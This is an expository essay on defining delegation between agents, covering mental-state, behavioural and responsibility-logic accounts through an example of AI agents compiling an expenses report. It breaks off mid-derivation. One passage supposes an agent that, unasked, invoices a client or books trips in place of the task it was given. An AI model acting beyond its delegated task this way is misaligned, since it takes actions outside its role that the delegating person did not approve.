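# Defining delegation between agents: behavioural and mental-state accounts

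## What delegation is and what a definition must settle

Delegation is a relation between two agents in which one gets a task done through the other. A car owner delegates a repair to a mechanic, a manager delegates the monthly accounts to a bookkeeper, and a software system may delegate part of its work to another. For now, "agent" means anything that can act, such as a person, a firm or a program, whether or not it has a mind.

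Several fields use the concept of delegation, each with its own emphasis. In contract law, delegation is the transfer of contractual duties to another party, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for AI agents, models its technical definition on the legal one. Researchers on AI agents tend to describe delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds responsibility and accountability to what is transferred. Philosophers and logicians ask the prior question of what makes it delegation when one agent acts and another gets what it wanted. Some look for the answer in the agents' beliefs and intentions, some in what the agents observably do, and some in a public act, such as an order or a request.

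### An expenses report

Mara is back from a work trip and needs an expenses report. She asks a planning agent, P, a program that splits up jobs and hands them out. P assigns the work to a worker agent, W. W passes the receipts to another agent, Z, which reads the amounts off them. W then fills in the report and returns it to P, which gives it to Mara.

The delegator is the agent that gets a task done through another, and the delegatee is the agent through which the task gets done. These are roles, and one agent can hold both: P is Mara's delegatee and W's delegator. (Older papers say client and contractor, or delegant and delegated agent.)

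A task is an action together with the result that the action is meant to bring about. Falcone and Castelfranchi pair the two in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* because whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. Mara names a result, a finished report, and leaves the action to P. W names an action, reading the receipts, and wants correct amounts from it. If Z reads every receipt perfectly but they are last year's receipts, Z has performed the action but W still lacks the result. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, use separate operators for being responsible for a state of affairs and being responsible for the performance of an action. In their logic, an agent can be responsible for an action that it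 never performs itself, for instance because it orders another agent to perform it.

A delegatee subdelegates when it passes all or part of its task to another agent. P subdelegates nearly the whole report, while W subdelegates only the reading of receipts. Designers can limit how many times a task is passed on. *Overlaying Governance* includes a type of delegation that may propagate only up to a fixed length. If the limit were two handovers, counting Mara's request as the first, W could not have brought in Z.

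"Responsibility" needs more care, because the word stands for several things at once. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separate four senses: being a cause of something, having tasks or duties that go with a role, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* has a homely example of the second sense, telling a colleague that it is her responsibility to analyse the blood samples. Three of these notions matter throughout what follows, and authority makes a fourth:

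- Task responsibility is being the one who has to see the task done. Once P has assigned the report, W has to see that a completed form comes back.
- Blame is for those at fault when things go wrong. If Mara knows that P often misreads dates and submits the report without a glance, she is to blame for the wrong dates in it.
- Liability is a legal duty to make good a harm, and it may exist without blame. If the report overcharges a client, Mara's employer may have to repay the money although nobody there did anything wrong.
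- Authority is the standing to permit or oblige another agent to act, or the permission so received. Mara can let P open her card statements because they are hers to share.

Agents are responsible in one of these senses but not in others more often than everyday talk suggests. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, no liability and no moral responsibility. They note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they argue that such systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. If that is right, W has to produce the report but can never be to blame for it. Causal responsibility is the weakest sense, because it requires only being one of the causes. Mara's request, P's assignment and Z's misreading are all causes of a wrong total on the form, so causation alone does not show who delegated what.

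### Belief, goal and intention

Many definitions of delegation rest on three notions from the philosophy of mind. A belief is what an agent takes to be true. A goal is a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about. An intention is a commitment to a course of action. Mara believes that P can compile reports, she has the goal of getting her money back, and she intends to get the report from P. If she had the belief and the goal but were still wondering whether to do the form herself, she would not yet have the intention. An agent can also intend only what it thinks possible, so Mara may wish that the hotel had been cheaper, but she cannot intend it.

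Delegation does not fit this vocabulary easily, because we usually intend our own actions, whereas Mara intends that P do something. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, start from such intentions. The delegator intends that the other agent will perform an action so that some goal comes about, and must therefore think it possible that the other will perform it. Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues, in *Delegation and mental states*, find that the standard formal definition of intention fits cooperation badly because it ties an intention to the agent's own action. They propose instead that an agent intends a result when it has that result as a goal and believes that the result will not come about without its intervention. Getting P to act can then count as Mara's intervention.

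### What delegation resembles

When Mara presses a key and her spreadsheet adds up a column, few people would say that she has delegated the addition. One possible reason is that a delegatee has some choice about the means. Falcone and Castelfranchi contrast a simple tool with a real collaborator, who can look after the delegator's interests by doing more than was asked, or something different. They add that delegation to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) emphasises acceptance instead. It describes activating a system as triggering something that cannot run without an external command, whereas delegation typically involves handing over a specific function and expecting some acceptance from the receiver. A program cannot decline a task, but the paper grants that a person can delegate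 to one by a one-sided act, so even on this account a lack of acceptance does not rule out delegation.

Other accounts require much less of a delegatee. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "mandate" for the record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. It treats a device's setpoint as a minimal, partial mandate, because whoever sets it gives the device the task of maintaining a condition. On this view, a thermostat would be a borderline delegatee. Tomašev and colleagues normally exclude tasks so simple that a subroutine could handle them, though they accept that an AI agent may delegate to a specialist model with no notable agency.

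In Mara's chain, it is unclear whether W delegates to Z. If Z turns images into numbers by one fixed procedure, W looks like someone using a tool. If Z has to decide which of two totals on a smudged receipt is right, "delegation" is a more natural word. An outsider who sees only receipts go in and numbers come out may be unable to tell which Z did.

Reliance is another concept close to delegation. Suppose a colleague uploads the hotel invoice after every trip, and Mara plans around this without telling him. Longin and Nguyen define reliance as the decision to exploit other agents' actions for one's own goals. They think delegation requires both reliance and that the delegator communicate it. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, silent reliance is already delegation, which they call weak. Troquard and colleagues speak of passive delegation when Gabriela merely expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom,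 and of active delegation when she forces the flatmate to do it. The disagreement is over whether the word "delegation" should cover cases where the delegator only expects the action. This broader use has a drawback, because the flatmate may have no idea that anyone is counting on the cleaning, and it would then be odd to infer that the flatmate owes it to Gabriela.

A request need not delegate anything either. Mara may ask P what mileage rate her firm pays, which P was already free to tell her. Longin and Nguyen hold that delegation, unlike a plain request, creates a norm, meaning a permission or an obligation. A car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car also gives the mechanic permission to work on it, which only the owner or someone in the owner's position can do. They also require that the action was forbidden to the delegatee beforehand. This seems too strong for Mara's case, because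 she would still appear to delegate the report even if P already had standing access to her receipts.

Some orders are delegations. In another case from Longin and Nguyen, a company president sends an employee to represent the firm at a press meeting, and the employee acquires a new obligation. But an order can also repeat an existing obligation. If P tells W a second time to finish the form, P has given an order but delegated nothing new. Permission alone is not delegation either, because someone can allow an agent to read receipts without asking it to do so.

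That leaves enabling, where one agent makes it possible for another to act. Norman and Reed discuss a mental health consultant who releases a patient from a closed ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. The consultant made the murder possible, and may have been negligent, but did not delegate it. In Norman and Reed's notation, the consultant is responsible for a possible future in which the patient is responsible for the deaths. Their formula for delegating a future task has the same form, so a definition needs something more to distinguish enabling from delegation. An obvious candidate is that the consultant never had the murder as a goal, which is a fact about the consultant's mind.

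### Where definitions divide, and how to test them

Much of the disagreement so far is about three questions. One is whose states or acts matter. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow delegation to exist in the mind of one party alone, so P could delegate to W regardless of W's internal states. But for what they call strict delegation, W must know that P is relying on it and accept the task.

A definition must also settle whether delegation requires communication. Longin and Nguyen say it does, but the flatmate case shows a drawback of requiring it.

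The last is whether the task must succeed, and here a little logic helps. Write S(x, A) for "x is responsible for achieving A". Norman and Reed take as an axiom that

S(x, A) → A

which means that if x is responsible for achieving A in this sense, then A is the case. They write x's delegation of A to y as S(x, S(y, A)). Applying the axiom once gives S(y, A), and applying it again gives A. So if W crashes halfway through the form, it is false in this logic that P delegated the report to W, though most people would say that P did delegate it and that nothing came of it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions concern what the delegator believes and wants, and a later crash leaves them as they were. Ordinary language may be partly at fault. "Mara got the report done through P" implies that a report exists. "Mara delegated the report to P" does not, and it is easy to slide from one sentence to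 the other.

A good definition of delegation should pass at least these tests:

1. It fits the clear cases, such as the mechanic and the employee at the press meeting.
2. It excludes the clear non-cases, such as the consultant and the spreadsheet.
3. It covers chains, so that it has a definite verdict on Mara and Z as well as on Mara and P.
4. A third party can apply it, with the evidence that a third party is likely to have.
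5. It supports judgements of responsibility, including judgements about tasks that failed.

What helps a definition pass one of these tests can make it harder to pass another. The consultant's lack of any murderous goal excludes that case, which helps with the second test, but the ward's records may not show what the consultant wanted, which hurts with the fourth. The fourth test matters most to engineers. *Overlaying Governance* aims at a definition that access-control software can evaluate, and such software has access only to intentions that someone has written down.

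Requiring communication conflicts with treating a chain of delegations as a delegation from its first agent to its last. Mara has never heard of Z and has sent it no message. If delegation requires a message from delegator to delegatee, Mara has delegated nothing to Z, even though each handover in the chain is a delegation. Norman and Reed link the ends of a chain by adopting the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, in symbols S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A). The maxim keeps Mara responsible for the report however many agents stand in between. It does not make her Z's delegator, and perhaps it need not, if we wanted the third test mainly to settle who is responsible.

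The fifth test is hard to reconcile with a success requirement. If only successful handovers count as delegation, then nobody delegated anything in the cases where people most want to know who failed to do what.

The proposals fall into three families. On a mental-state account, delegation consists in what the agents believe, want and intend. On a behavioural account, it consists in observable actions, their results and the dependence of one agent's results on another's actions. On a public-act account, it consists in a communicative act that creates permissions, obligations or commitments. The families can overlap. Longin and Nguyen, for example, call delegation intrinsically a communicative act but define that act largely by what the speaker intends, because they hold that observable social facts are only the public expression of internal ones.

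## Delegation defined by the delegator's beliefs and intentions

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, gave a detailed mental-state account in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They had three reasons for wanting such a theory. First, people often describe a software agent as something that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, which already presupposes delegation. Second, an agent's autonomy depends on the kind and amount of delegation it has received. Third, cooperation needs both delegation by one agent and a matching attitude, which they call adoption, in the other. An agent adopts another agent's goal when it has that goal because the other has it, and only for as long as the other does.

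A delegator needs or likes an action of another agent and includes it in the delegator's own plan. The kinds of delegation differ in what the delegator does to bring about that action and in what the other agent knows.

### From counting on someone to agreeing with them

In weak delegation the delegator asks for nothing and influences nobody. Falcone and Castelfranchi give it these conditions:

- (a) Achieving the task is one of the delegator's goals.
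- (b) The delegator believes that some other agent has the power to achieve it.
- (c) The delegator believes that this agent will achieve it in time. If the agent has a mind, the delegator also believes that it intends to.
- (d) The delegator prefers to achieve the task through this agent.
- (e) The delegator has the goal of achieving the task through this agent.
- (f) Given (e), the delegator has the goal of not achieving the task itself.

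Suppose Mara's colleague uploads the hotel invoice after every trip. Mara wants the invoice in the system, knows that he can upload it, expects him to do so before the deadline, and would rather he did it than do it herself. So (a) to (d) hold, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call the potential for relying on someone, or trust. Mara could still upload the invoice herself. Once she takes the upload off her own to-do list and plans the rest of the claim around his doing it, (e) and (f) hold too, and she has decided to rely on him.

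"Prefers" in (d) is a technical term meaning that Mara believes she depends on her colleague, either for the task itself or for a broader goal that includes it. For example, she could upload an invoice without help, but she may need help to upload it and still catch her train.

All of these conditions are about Mara. Her colleague appears only in her beliefs, which may be false. If he left the firm yesterday and she has not heard, she has still weakly delegated today's upload to him. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this, since they allow delegation to exist in one agent's mind alone. They add that at this basic level the delegatee need not be a cognitive agent (one with beliefs and goals), so the second half of (c) applies only to delegatees with minds. A homeowner who goes on holiday trusting the thermostat to keep the pipes from freezing meets the remaining conditions.

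A gardener who leaves the watering to the rain also meets conditions (a) to (f), unless rain does not count as an agent, and the conditions do not determine whether it does. The same problem arises with the spreadsheet that adds up Mara's column, because she wants the total, believes that the spreadsheet will produce it, and does not plan to do the sum in her head. The conditions therefore need a separate definition of "agent" to exclude clear cases of non-delegation.

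Suppose Gabriela's flatmate sometimes cleans the bathroom, and she mentions that her parents are coming on Sunday because she knows this will get him to clean it. She hasn't asked him to clean and he hasn't agreed to, but she has influenced him, which weak delegation rules out. Her remark is an example of what Troquard and colleagues call "mild" delegation, which they list between the weak and strict forms. She now expects him to clean if she mentions her parents, rather than regardless of what she does. He need not know that she had a plan.

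Strict delegation requires an explicit agreement. Before the agreement, the delegator satisfies (a), (b) and (d), and the delegatee believes that it has the power to achieve the task. Afterwards, ten things must be mutual beliefs, which means that both agents believe them, both believe that the other believes them, and so on. Six of the ten are the weak conditions again. The other four concern the delegatee:

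- It believes that it has the power to achieve the task.
- It believes that the delegator has the task as a goal.
- It intends to achieve the task for the delegator.
- It has a social commitment to the delegator to achieve it.

Strict delegation requires much more of P than weak delegation does. If Mara merely counts on P to compile her report, P needs no beliefs or intentions. If she delegates strictly, P must believe that she wants the report and intend to produce it for her, and each must have beliefs about what the other believes. Falcone and Castelfranchi also count commitments among the mental ingredients of delegation, but P's social commitment to Mara seems to be at least partly a relation between the two of them. If P changed its mind, it would no longer intend to produce the report, but we would normally say that it was still committed to her.

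### Open and closed delegation

Delegations also differ in how fully the delegator specifies the task. In closed delegation, the delegator believes it has specified the task completely, and expects the delegatee only to execute one or more elementary actions. In open delegation, the delegator believes the specification is incomplete. It may have named only a result, or an action so abstract that the delegatee has to work out the steps. Mara's request for an expenses report is open. W's request to Z is nearly closed if Z only has to copy the printed total from each receipt.

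Because the distinction depends on belief, the delegator and the delegate can disagree about which kind of delegation is taking place. Mara may think she told P exactly which form to use, while P believes it may choose among three. This can happen even if neither is careless, because an instruction that seems complete to the person giving it can seem like an outline to the agent carrying it out.

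A task can also leave open whether and when to act. "If the hotel cost more than 200 euros a night, ask my manager for approval" gives P a definite condition to check, while "If approval is needed, get it" leaves P to work out when approval is needed. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the second as another kind of open delegation. They add that even the first leaves P some discretion, because checking a condition can take planning.

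Delegators leave tasks open partly to save effort and partly because they lack the skill to specify them. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, put more weight on the delegator's ignorance of the world. The best way to do a task often depends on facts that only the agent on the spot can find out, so they argue that a delegator that wants to benefit from local knowledge cannot specify the task fully. For example, Mara cannot tell P in advance how to treat a receipt whose currency she has forgotten.

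As a result, each part of the plan is known to some agent, but possibly no agent knows the whole plan. Mara does not know how P divides up the work, and Z does not know what the amounts are for.

A delegator who hands over an open task also hands over decisions. P has to look for a plan, and sometimes choose between plans, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call P's discretion. They measure a delegatee's autonomy by how open its task is, how many decisions come with it, and how much of the checking the delegator gives up. The delegator's trust has to match this autonomy, but it can be selective. For example, someone who trusts W to read receipts but not to interpret tax rules can delegate the reading and make the tax decisions themselves.

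A delegatee with discretion may do something other than what the delegator asked, even when it is trying to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify help by how far it departs from the request. P gives literal help if it compiles the report as Mara asked, and overhelp if it also books her next trip because it can see one in her calendar. If P works from her card statement because half the receipts are unreadable, it gives critical help, which achieves her result by a different action. If P discovers that the client had agreed to pay all travel costs, and so invoices the client instead of writing a report, it gives hyper-critical help. Mara gets her money, but P has neither performed the action nor produced the result she delegated.

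According to the theory, she delegated the report because she already had the relevant beliefs and goals, and P's initiative does not change that. She may still object to what P did, since the invoice could clash with her other plans, P could be wrong about what the client agreed to, or writing to clients could be outside P's role.

### The logic of 2007

Troquard and colleagues put part of this theory into a formal logic. They begin with a flaw they find in Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 definition of intention. Roughly, that definition says an agent intends a result if it persistently wants the result and, in every future it prefers, some action of its own leads to a state in which the result holds. Suppose a man wants to visit a shoe shop on Saturday and also wants the whole weekend to be sunny. In every future he prefers, he goes to the shop and the sun is shining when he gets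 there. By this definition, he intends that it be sunny, because the definition doesn't require his going to the shop to cause the sunshine.

To supply the missing connection, they use an operator from logics of action. These logics picture time as a tree. Each path through the tree is one complete way things could go, and at any moment an agent's options divide up the paths that are still open. By choosing an option, the agent rules out the paths that do not belong to it. Four operators are needed, with x standing for an agent and A for a state of affairs:

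- Stit(x, A) means that x sees to it that A. It is true when A holds on every path that x's present choice leaves open.
- Bel(x, A) means that x believes that A. It is true when A holds in every situation compatible with x's beliefs.
- Pref(x, A) means that x wants A to be true. It is true when A holds in every situation that x prefers.
- F A means that A is true now or will be true at some later point on the path.

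If the claim is lodged on every path still open when Mara presses "submit", then Mara sees to it that the claim is lodged. If it also depends on whether an accounts clerk opens the inbox, she does not see to it alone, though she and the clerk might together. Stit(−x, A) means that everyone except x, taken together, sees to it that A. The logic also assumes that agents choose independently, so no agent's choice can remove another's options at the same moment.

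Intention is then, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

Int(x, A) = Pref(x, F A) ∧ ¬Bel(x, A) ∧ Bel(x, ¬Stit(−x, F A))

An agent x intends A when x wants A to come about, does not believe that A is already the case, and believes that everyone else's choices do not guarantee it. Troquard and colleagues read the last clause as a belief that x's own intervention is needed. It rules out the man at the shoe shop intending a sunny weekend, because he thinks that if the weekend is going to be sunny, it will be sunny whatever he does.

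The two definitions of delegation share most of their parts. Let x be the delegator and y the delegatee, and let D stand for Stit(−x, F Stit(y, A)), which means that the choices of everyone except x guarantee that y will at some point see to it that A. Then:

Passive(x, y, A) = Pref(x, F Stit(y, A)) ∧ ¬Bel(x, A) ∧ ¬Bel(x, ¬D)

Active(x, y, A) = Pref(x, F Stit(y, A)) ∧ ¬Bel(x, A) ∧ Bel(x, ¬D) ∧ ¬Bel(x, F Stit(−y, A))

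In both passive and active delegation, x wants y to see to it that A, and does not believe that A is already true. A passive delegator thinks it possible that y will do this whatever x does. An active delegator believes that y is not guaranteed to do it without x. The active delegator must also not believe that the agents other than y will see to A without y's help.

In these formulas, only the delegator x has beliefs and wants. The delegatee y needs only choices, so the logic preserves Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim that a delegatee may lack a mind. Unlike Norman and Reed's logic, it also allows delegations to fail, because Stit(y, A) appears only as something x wants or believes.

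Two theorems follow. Their proofs rely on the fact that Stit(y, A) implies A (if y sees to it that A, then A is true) and on the assumption that agents believe the logical consequences of their beliefs.

*Passive delegation excludes intending the result.* If Passive(x, y, A), then x intends neither A nor Stit(y, A).

Intending Stit(y, A) would require Bel(x, ¬D), but passive delegation requires that x not have this belief. Suppose instead that x intends A. Then x believes that the others do not guarantee F A. If the others guaranteed that y would see to A, they would also guarantee F A, because Stit(y, A) implies A. So x must also believe ¬D, which is the same contradiction.

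*Active delegation entails intending that the delegatee bring the result about.* If Active(x, y, A), then x intends Stit(y, A).

This intention has three clauses. Two of them, Pref(x, F Stit(y, A)) and Bel(x, ¬D), are also clauses of active delegation. The third, that x does not believe Stit(y, A), follows from active delegation, which requires that x not believe A. If x believed Stit(y, A), x would also believe A.

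The second proof never uses the last clause of active delegation. Troquard and colleagues use that clause in another result to show that x cannot actively delegate A to y while believing that a third agent will see to A whatever x does. This seems too strict. Mara might be sure that her assistant will compile the report and still ask P to compile one as a backup. It would be natural to say that she delegated the report to P, but the definition does not allow it.

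### Mara and P

Suppose first that P automatically compiles a report after every trip and that Mara cannot stop it. She wants P to produce the report, does not think it exists yet, and thinks P may well produce it whatever she does. This is passive delegation. The first theorem implies that she does not intend that there be a report, which seems right, since she is only waiting for one.

Now suppose that P does nothing until somebody asks. Mara believes that P might not compile the report without her, and she does not expect the report to appear without P. This is active delegation, and by the second theorem she intends that P see to it that the report exists. But she may not intend the report itself. If she thinks her assistant might compile one anyway, she believes that P's producing the report depends on her, but not that the report's existence does.

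Once Mara has sent the request, the verdict depends too much on whether she can still cancel it. If she can, everyone else's choices do not guarantee the report, she knows this, and she is still actively delegating. If she cannot, and she believes P is certain to finish, her delegation has become passive, and by the first theorem she no longer intends the report.

The definition is meant to require that delegator x believes its intervention is needed, but the formula requires only a belief that the others do not guarantee the result. That is true when x has to help, but also when x could merely prevent the result. Consequently, an agent that believes it can veto one of its own goals intends that goal, which Troquard and colleagues list among the properties of their logic. For example, if Gabriela knows she can always bolt the bathroom door, then by the formulas she actively delegates the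 cleaning to her flatmate, even though she has never mentioned it and this was their example of passive delegation. The same happens if she thinks he could still change his mind, because then nobody's present choices guarantee that he will clean. A better clause would state that the result will not come about if x does nothing.

In another respect, the passive definition is too broad. Falcone and Castelfranchi's condition (c) requires the delegator to believe that the delegatee will do the task, whereas passive delegation requires only that the delegator not rule this out. If Mara wants a colleague to nominate her for a prize and thinks there is a small chance that he will, then by this definition she has passively delegated the nomination to him, although she is only hoping that he will do it.

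There is a more serious problem with Pref. The logic selects an agent's preferred situations from among those that it believes possible. Anything true in all the situations Mara believes possible is therefore true in all the situations she prefers, so that

Bel(x, A) → Pref(x, A)

and whatever she believes, she also "wants". If she is convinced that the finance office will reject her taxi fare whatever she does, it follows that she has passively delegated the rejection.

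This matters for the mental health consultant, who seemed not to have delegated his patient's murders because he never had them as a goal. Suppose he is certain the patient will kill if released and dreads it, but signs the form anyway under pressure to free a bed. Because he believes the killing will happen, the axiom implies that he wants it. He also believes that it is not guaranteed without his signature, and that nobody but the patient will bring it about. He therefore meets every clause of active delegation, and by the second theorem he intends that the patient commit the murders. He may well deserve severe blame, but the definition is wrong to count him as having delegated the murders.

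A weaker axiom would avoid this problem. Longin and Nguyen assume only that an agent cannot choose what it believes to be false, so it can believe many things without wanting them. Neither proof above uses the stronger axiom, so both theorems would still hold. The result about the man at the shoe shop would hold too. The problem looks like a flaw in one formalisation rather than in the idea that delegation is mental.

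### The argument from identical behaviour

Troquard and colleagues state that delegation "is intrinsically an intentional notion" and criticise earlier logics, Norman and Reed's among them, for trying to do without mental states. They offer little argument for this in the paper itself. The most natural one goes as follows:

1. Two cases can match in everything that the agents outwardly do, although one is delegation and the other is not.
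2. In such cases, the only difference is in the agents' minds.
3. So delegation is a mental notion.

Mara does nothing about the invoice, and her colleague uploads it. She has weakly delegated the upload if she was counting on him to do it, but not if she had forgotten that anyone needed the invoice. This contrast will not persuade someone who denies that silent reliance is delegation, since they would say she delegated nothing in either case.

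Suppose two consultants sign the same release form for the same patient. One is careless, while the other wants a certain family dead and has worked out that the patient, once released, will kill them. The ward's records would not distinguish the two consultants, but it is at least plausible that only the second gets the murder done through the patient. Some people would prefer to say that the second consultant used the patient rather than delegated to him. Even so, the consultant's aim clearly makes some difference to what he has done.

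Premise 2 is harder to defend as a general claim, because it is unclear how much behaviour has to match. If Mara's colleague fell ill, the Mara who was counting on him would upload the invoice herself, and the forgetful Mara would not, so they behave alike only while nothing goes wrong. A defender of the mental-state account can reply that Mara would act differently because she believes and wants different things, so the mental difference comes first. That may be right, but the premise then depends on beliefs and wants being more than patterns in what an agent does and would do, which many philosophers deny.

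Non-mental facts can differ too. Suppose a fraudster sells the same car to two buyers, and each believes she owns it. Each calls the same mechanic and asks him, in the same words, to repair it. Their behaviour, beliefs and intentions match, but only one of them owns the car, and only she can give the mechanic permission to work on it. Anyone who thinks that delegating a repair includes giving permission will conclude that she has delegated and the other buyer has only tried to. Falcone and Castelfranchi could answer that both have delegated and that permission is a separate matter. But that answer relies on their own definition, which the argument was supposed to support.

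The conclusion also does not follow, because the example of the two consultants shows only that a delegator's aims can affect whether there is delegation, not that beliefs and intentions are enough for it. Similarly, a genuine banknote and a forgery may differ only in where they were printed, but it does not follow that coming from the right press is all it takes to be money.

### The flatmate and the silent manager

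Suppose Gabriela's flatmate has cleaned the bathroom every Saturday for a year, though she has never asked him to. She has therefore stopped thinking of it as her job, and has invited her parents for Sunday. This week he goes hiking instead. All the conditions of weak delegation held on Friday night, but if Gabriela complained that he had neglected a task she delegated to him, he could fairly answer that she had never delegated it.

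The best reply is that the complaint assumes a stronger kind of delegation than the one the definition describes. Conditions (a) to (f) give the flatmate no duty, since commitment comes in only with strict delegation and he never agreed to anything. IGI Global's *What is Goal-Delegation*, a dictionary entry from a handbook on multi-agent systems, explicitly allows the other agent to be unaware of the delegation and treats the concept as more basic than the institutional one that organisations use. This breadth is useful because every condition of weak delegation reappears in strict delegation, so the theory can treat counting on someone as the common core of a range of cases. The theory also explains Gabriela's behaviour, since she bought no bleach and invited guests for the same reasons she would have had if he had promised.

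This defends the theory as an account of how agents plan around each other. But if the word "delegated" is used this broadly, learning that Gabriela delegated the cleaning does not tell us whether her flatmate had to do it. Longin and Nguyen would instead call this case reliance.

A harder case for the theory is a manager who wants an employee to write the quarterly summary but never tells him. She believes that he will not write it unless she prompts him. She knows that it does not exist yet, and she does not expect anyone to produce it without him. She intends to mention it to him but keeps forgetting. She still satisfies every clause of active delegation, because none requires her to act. Yet if the summary were missing at the end of the quarter, she could hardly claim to have delegated it.

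Troquard and colleagues' account of intention offers a partial answer. The philosopher Michael Bratman held that anyone who intends a result also intends to do something towards it. Troquard and colleagues require only the belief that one's intervention is needed, which they see as the start of planning. An active delegator, they write, has either decided on a plan to induce the other agent to act or is at least convinced that she must do something. The manager has reached this stage but gone no further. On this reading, the formula describes the state of mind that leads to delegation. It leaves out part of what they set out to define, because in their informal description of active delegation the delegator also acts in order to induce the other agent to do the task.

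So the best reply is to restore the requirement that the delegator has done something with the intention of getting the delegatee to see to the task. Longin and Nguyen's formal definitions already include a clause requiring the delegator to perform some act. The delegator's mind would still matter. If the employee overheard the manager complaining about the missing summary and wrote it on his own initiative, she would not have delegated it, because she was not trying to get him to write it. But active delegation would no longer consist only in what the delegator believes and wants. If two managers had the same beliefs and the same intention to ask, but only one had sent the message, only that manager would have delegated the summary.

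## Delegation defined by actions and their results

The manager who wants a summary but never asks for it meets a mental-state definition without delegating anything. People can also delegate without meeting such a definition. Norman and Reed mention a teacher who gives a task to a group of students without believing they are competent to complete it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions include the belief that the delegatee can do the task and will do it, so on their account the teacher has delegated nothing. Falcone and Castelfranchi could reply that the teacher really delegates the attempt, which the students can manage. But the teacher told the students to solve the problem, so an honest attempt alone would not fulfil the request.

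Cases like these make it tempting to ignore what the delegator thinks and to look only at what the agents do.

### A definition for an observer

The following definition is a reconstruction of the behavioural idea in its simplest form, rather than any one author's proposal. A delegates a task to B if:

1. A issues a specification of the task.
2. B does the task or attempts it.
3. B would not have done so if A had not issued the specification.
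4. A uses the result.

Someone with access to the message logs could check most of this for P and W, since the logs show that P sent W a description of the report, W filled in a form, and P passed the form to Mara. Checking clause 3 takes more than logs, but because W is a program, an engineer can restart it without the message and see whether it still produces a report. None of these checks requires finding out what P believes, or whether P believes anything.

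The definition also plausibly excludes some hard cases. The silent manager issued no specification, and neither did Gabriela when she merely expected her flatmate to clean. The consultant who released his patient never specified a murder.

Clause 4 is a problem when a task fails. If W crashes halfway through the form, P has nothing to use, so by clause 4 P delegated nothing, even though clause 2 allows for mere attempts. But we need the clause to distinguish a manager from the secretary who types and sends the manager's instructions. A weaker version would require only that A is set up to use the result. P would meet this condition even if the form never arrived, because P's code contains a step that takes W's form as input.

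Clause 3 is wrong. Suppose Mara's assistant would have asked P for the same report an hour later if Mara had not. P would have produced the report even without Mara's request, but Mara still delegated it. A better clause would require that B acts because of A's specification. The logs can provide evidence of this by recording that P began work when it read Mara's message.

Even with these repairs, the definition is too broad. Mara's spreadsheet satisfies it, since she specifies a sum, the spreadsheet computes it because she did, and she uses the total. Requiring B to have some choice about the means would exclude the spreadsheet, but not the following case. A researcher ends a paper by describing an experiment that somebody ought to run. Another lab runs it because of the paper, and she uses the data in her next paper. She has not delegated the experiment to the lab, and if the lab gives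 up halfway she has no grounds for complaint. Requiring her to address the description to the lab would not be enough either, because she could send it as a friendly suggestion, which the lab would be free to ignore. Someone who accepts a delegated task takes on an obligation.

### Responsibility for results and for actions

Norman and Reed supply this missing element. They treat delegation as a special case of responsibility, in which some action, often a message, transfers responsibility from one agent to another. Their logic, from *A formal characterisation of Hamblin's action-state semantics* (Reed and Norman, 2007), has one operator for results and another for actions. S(x, A), as before, means that x is responsible for achieving A, while T(x, α) means that x is responsible for performing the action α. Mara's request to P concerns a result (S), and W's request to Z concerns an action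 (T). Unlike Falcone and Castelfranchi, Norman and Reed allow an agent to delegate a result alone or an action alone.

Neither operator mentions beliefs or wants. Neither mentions observable behaviour either. A model in this logic consists of states, the actions that lead from one state to the next, and, for each state, a list of what each agent is responsible for. The axioms limit what can be on the lists, but they don't explain how an observer could find out. The most important ones are:

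- **Success.** S(x, A) → A, and likewise T(x, α) → α.
- **Conjunction.** S(x, A ∧ B) ↔ S(x, A) ∧ S(x, B), and likewise for T. An agent is responsible for two things together exactly when it is responsible for each.
- **Substitution.** If A and B are logically equivalent, then S(x, A) ↔ S(x, B), and likewise for T.
- **Acting through another.** S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A), and S(x, T(y, α)) → T(x, α).

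The last of these, the legal maxim, sounds like a substantial claim about delegation, and Norman and Reed introduce it as a separate axiom. But for results, it already follows from the other three:

1. By success, S(y, A) → A.
2. So S(y, A) is equivalent to S(y, A) ∧ A.
3. By substitution, S(x, S(y, A)) implies S(x, S(y, A) ∧ A).
4. By conjunction, this implies S(x, A).

In this logic, then, an agent responsible for something is responsible for everything that thing logically entails, and the maxim for results is one instance of this. Anyone who doubts the maxim for results must also give up one of the other principles. The version for actions needs its own axiom, because S applies only to states of affairs and the last step would apply it to an action.

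S has to allow an agent to be responsible for something that another agent freely does, so it cannot mean the same as "seeing to it that" in the logics of action behind the 2007 definitions. Norman and Reed cite a proof by the logician Brian Chellas that, in a well-known logic of that kind, one agent never sees to it that another agent sees to something, because agents choose independently. If S had that meaning, S(x, S(y, A)) would be false whenever x and y were different agents, and the formula for delegation would never apply.

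### From an instruction to responsibility

In Norman and Reed's main example, an agent has to submit a report because of the position it holds. It has no resources to do so itself, but it has authority over another agent. P is in much the same situation with W. Let α be the production of the report, and suppose that P has authority over W and that both know this. The derivation then goes as follows:

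1. P instructs W to take responsibility for α. The content of the instruction is T(W, α).
2. The instruction gives W a social commitment to P, written SCOMM(P, W, T(W, α)). W now has to adopt a strategy for meeting it.
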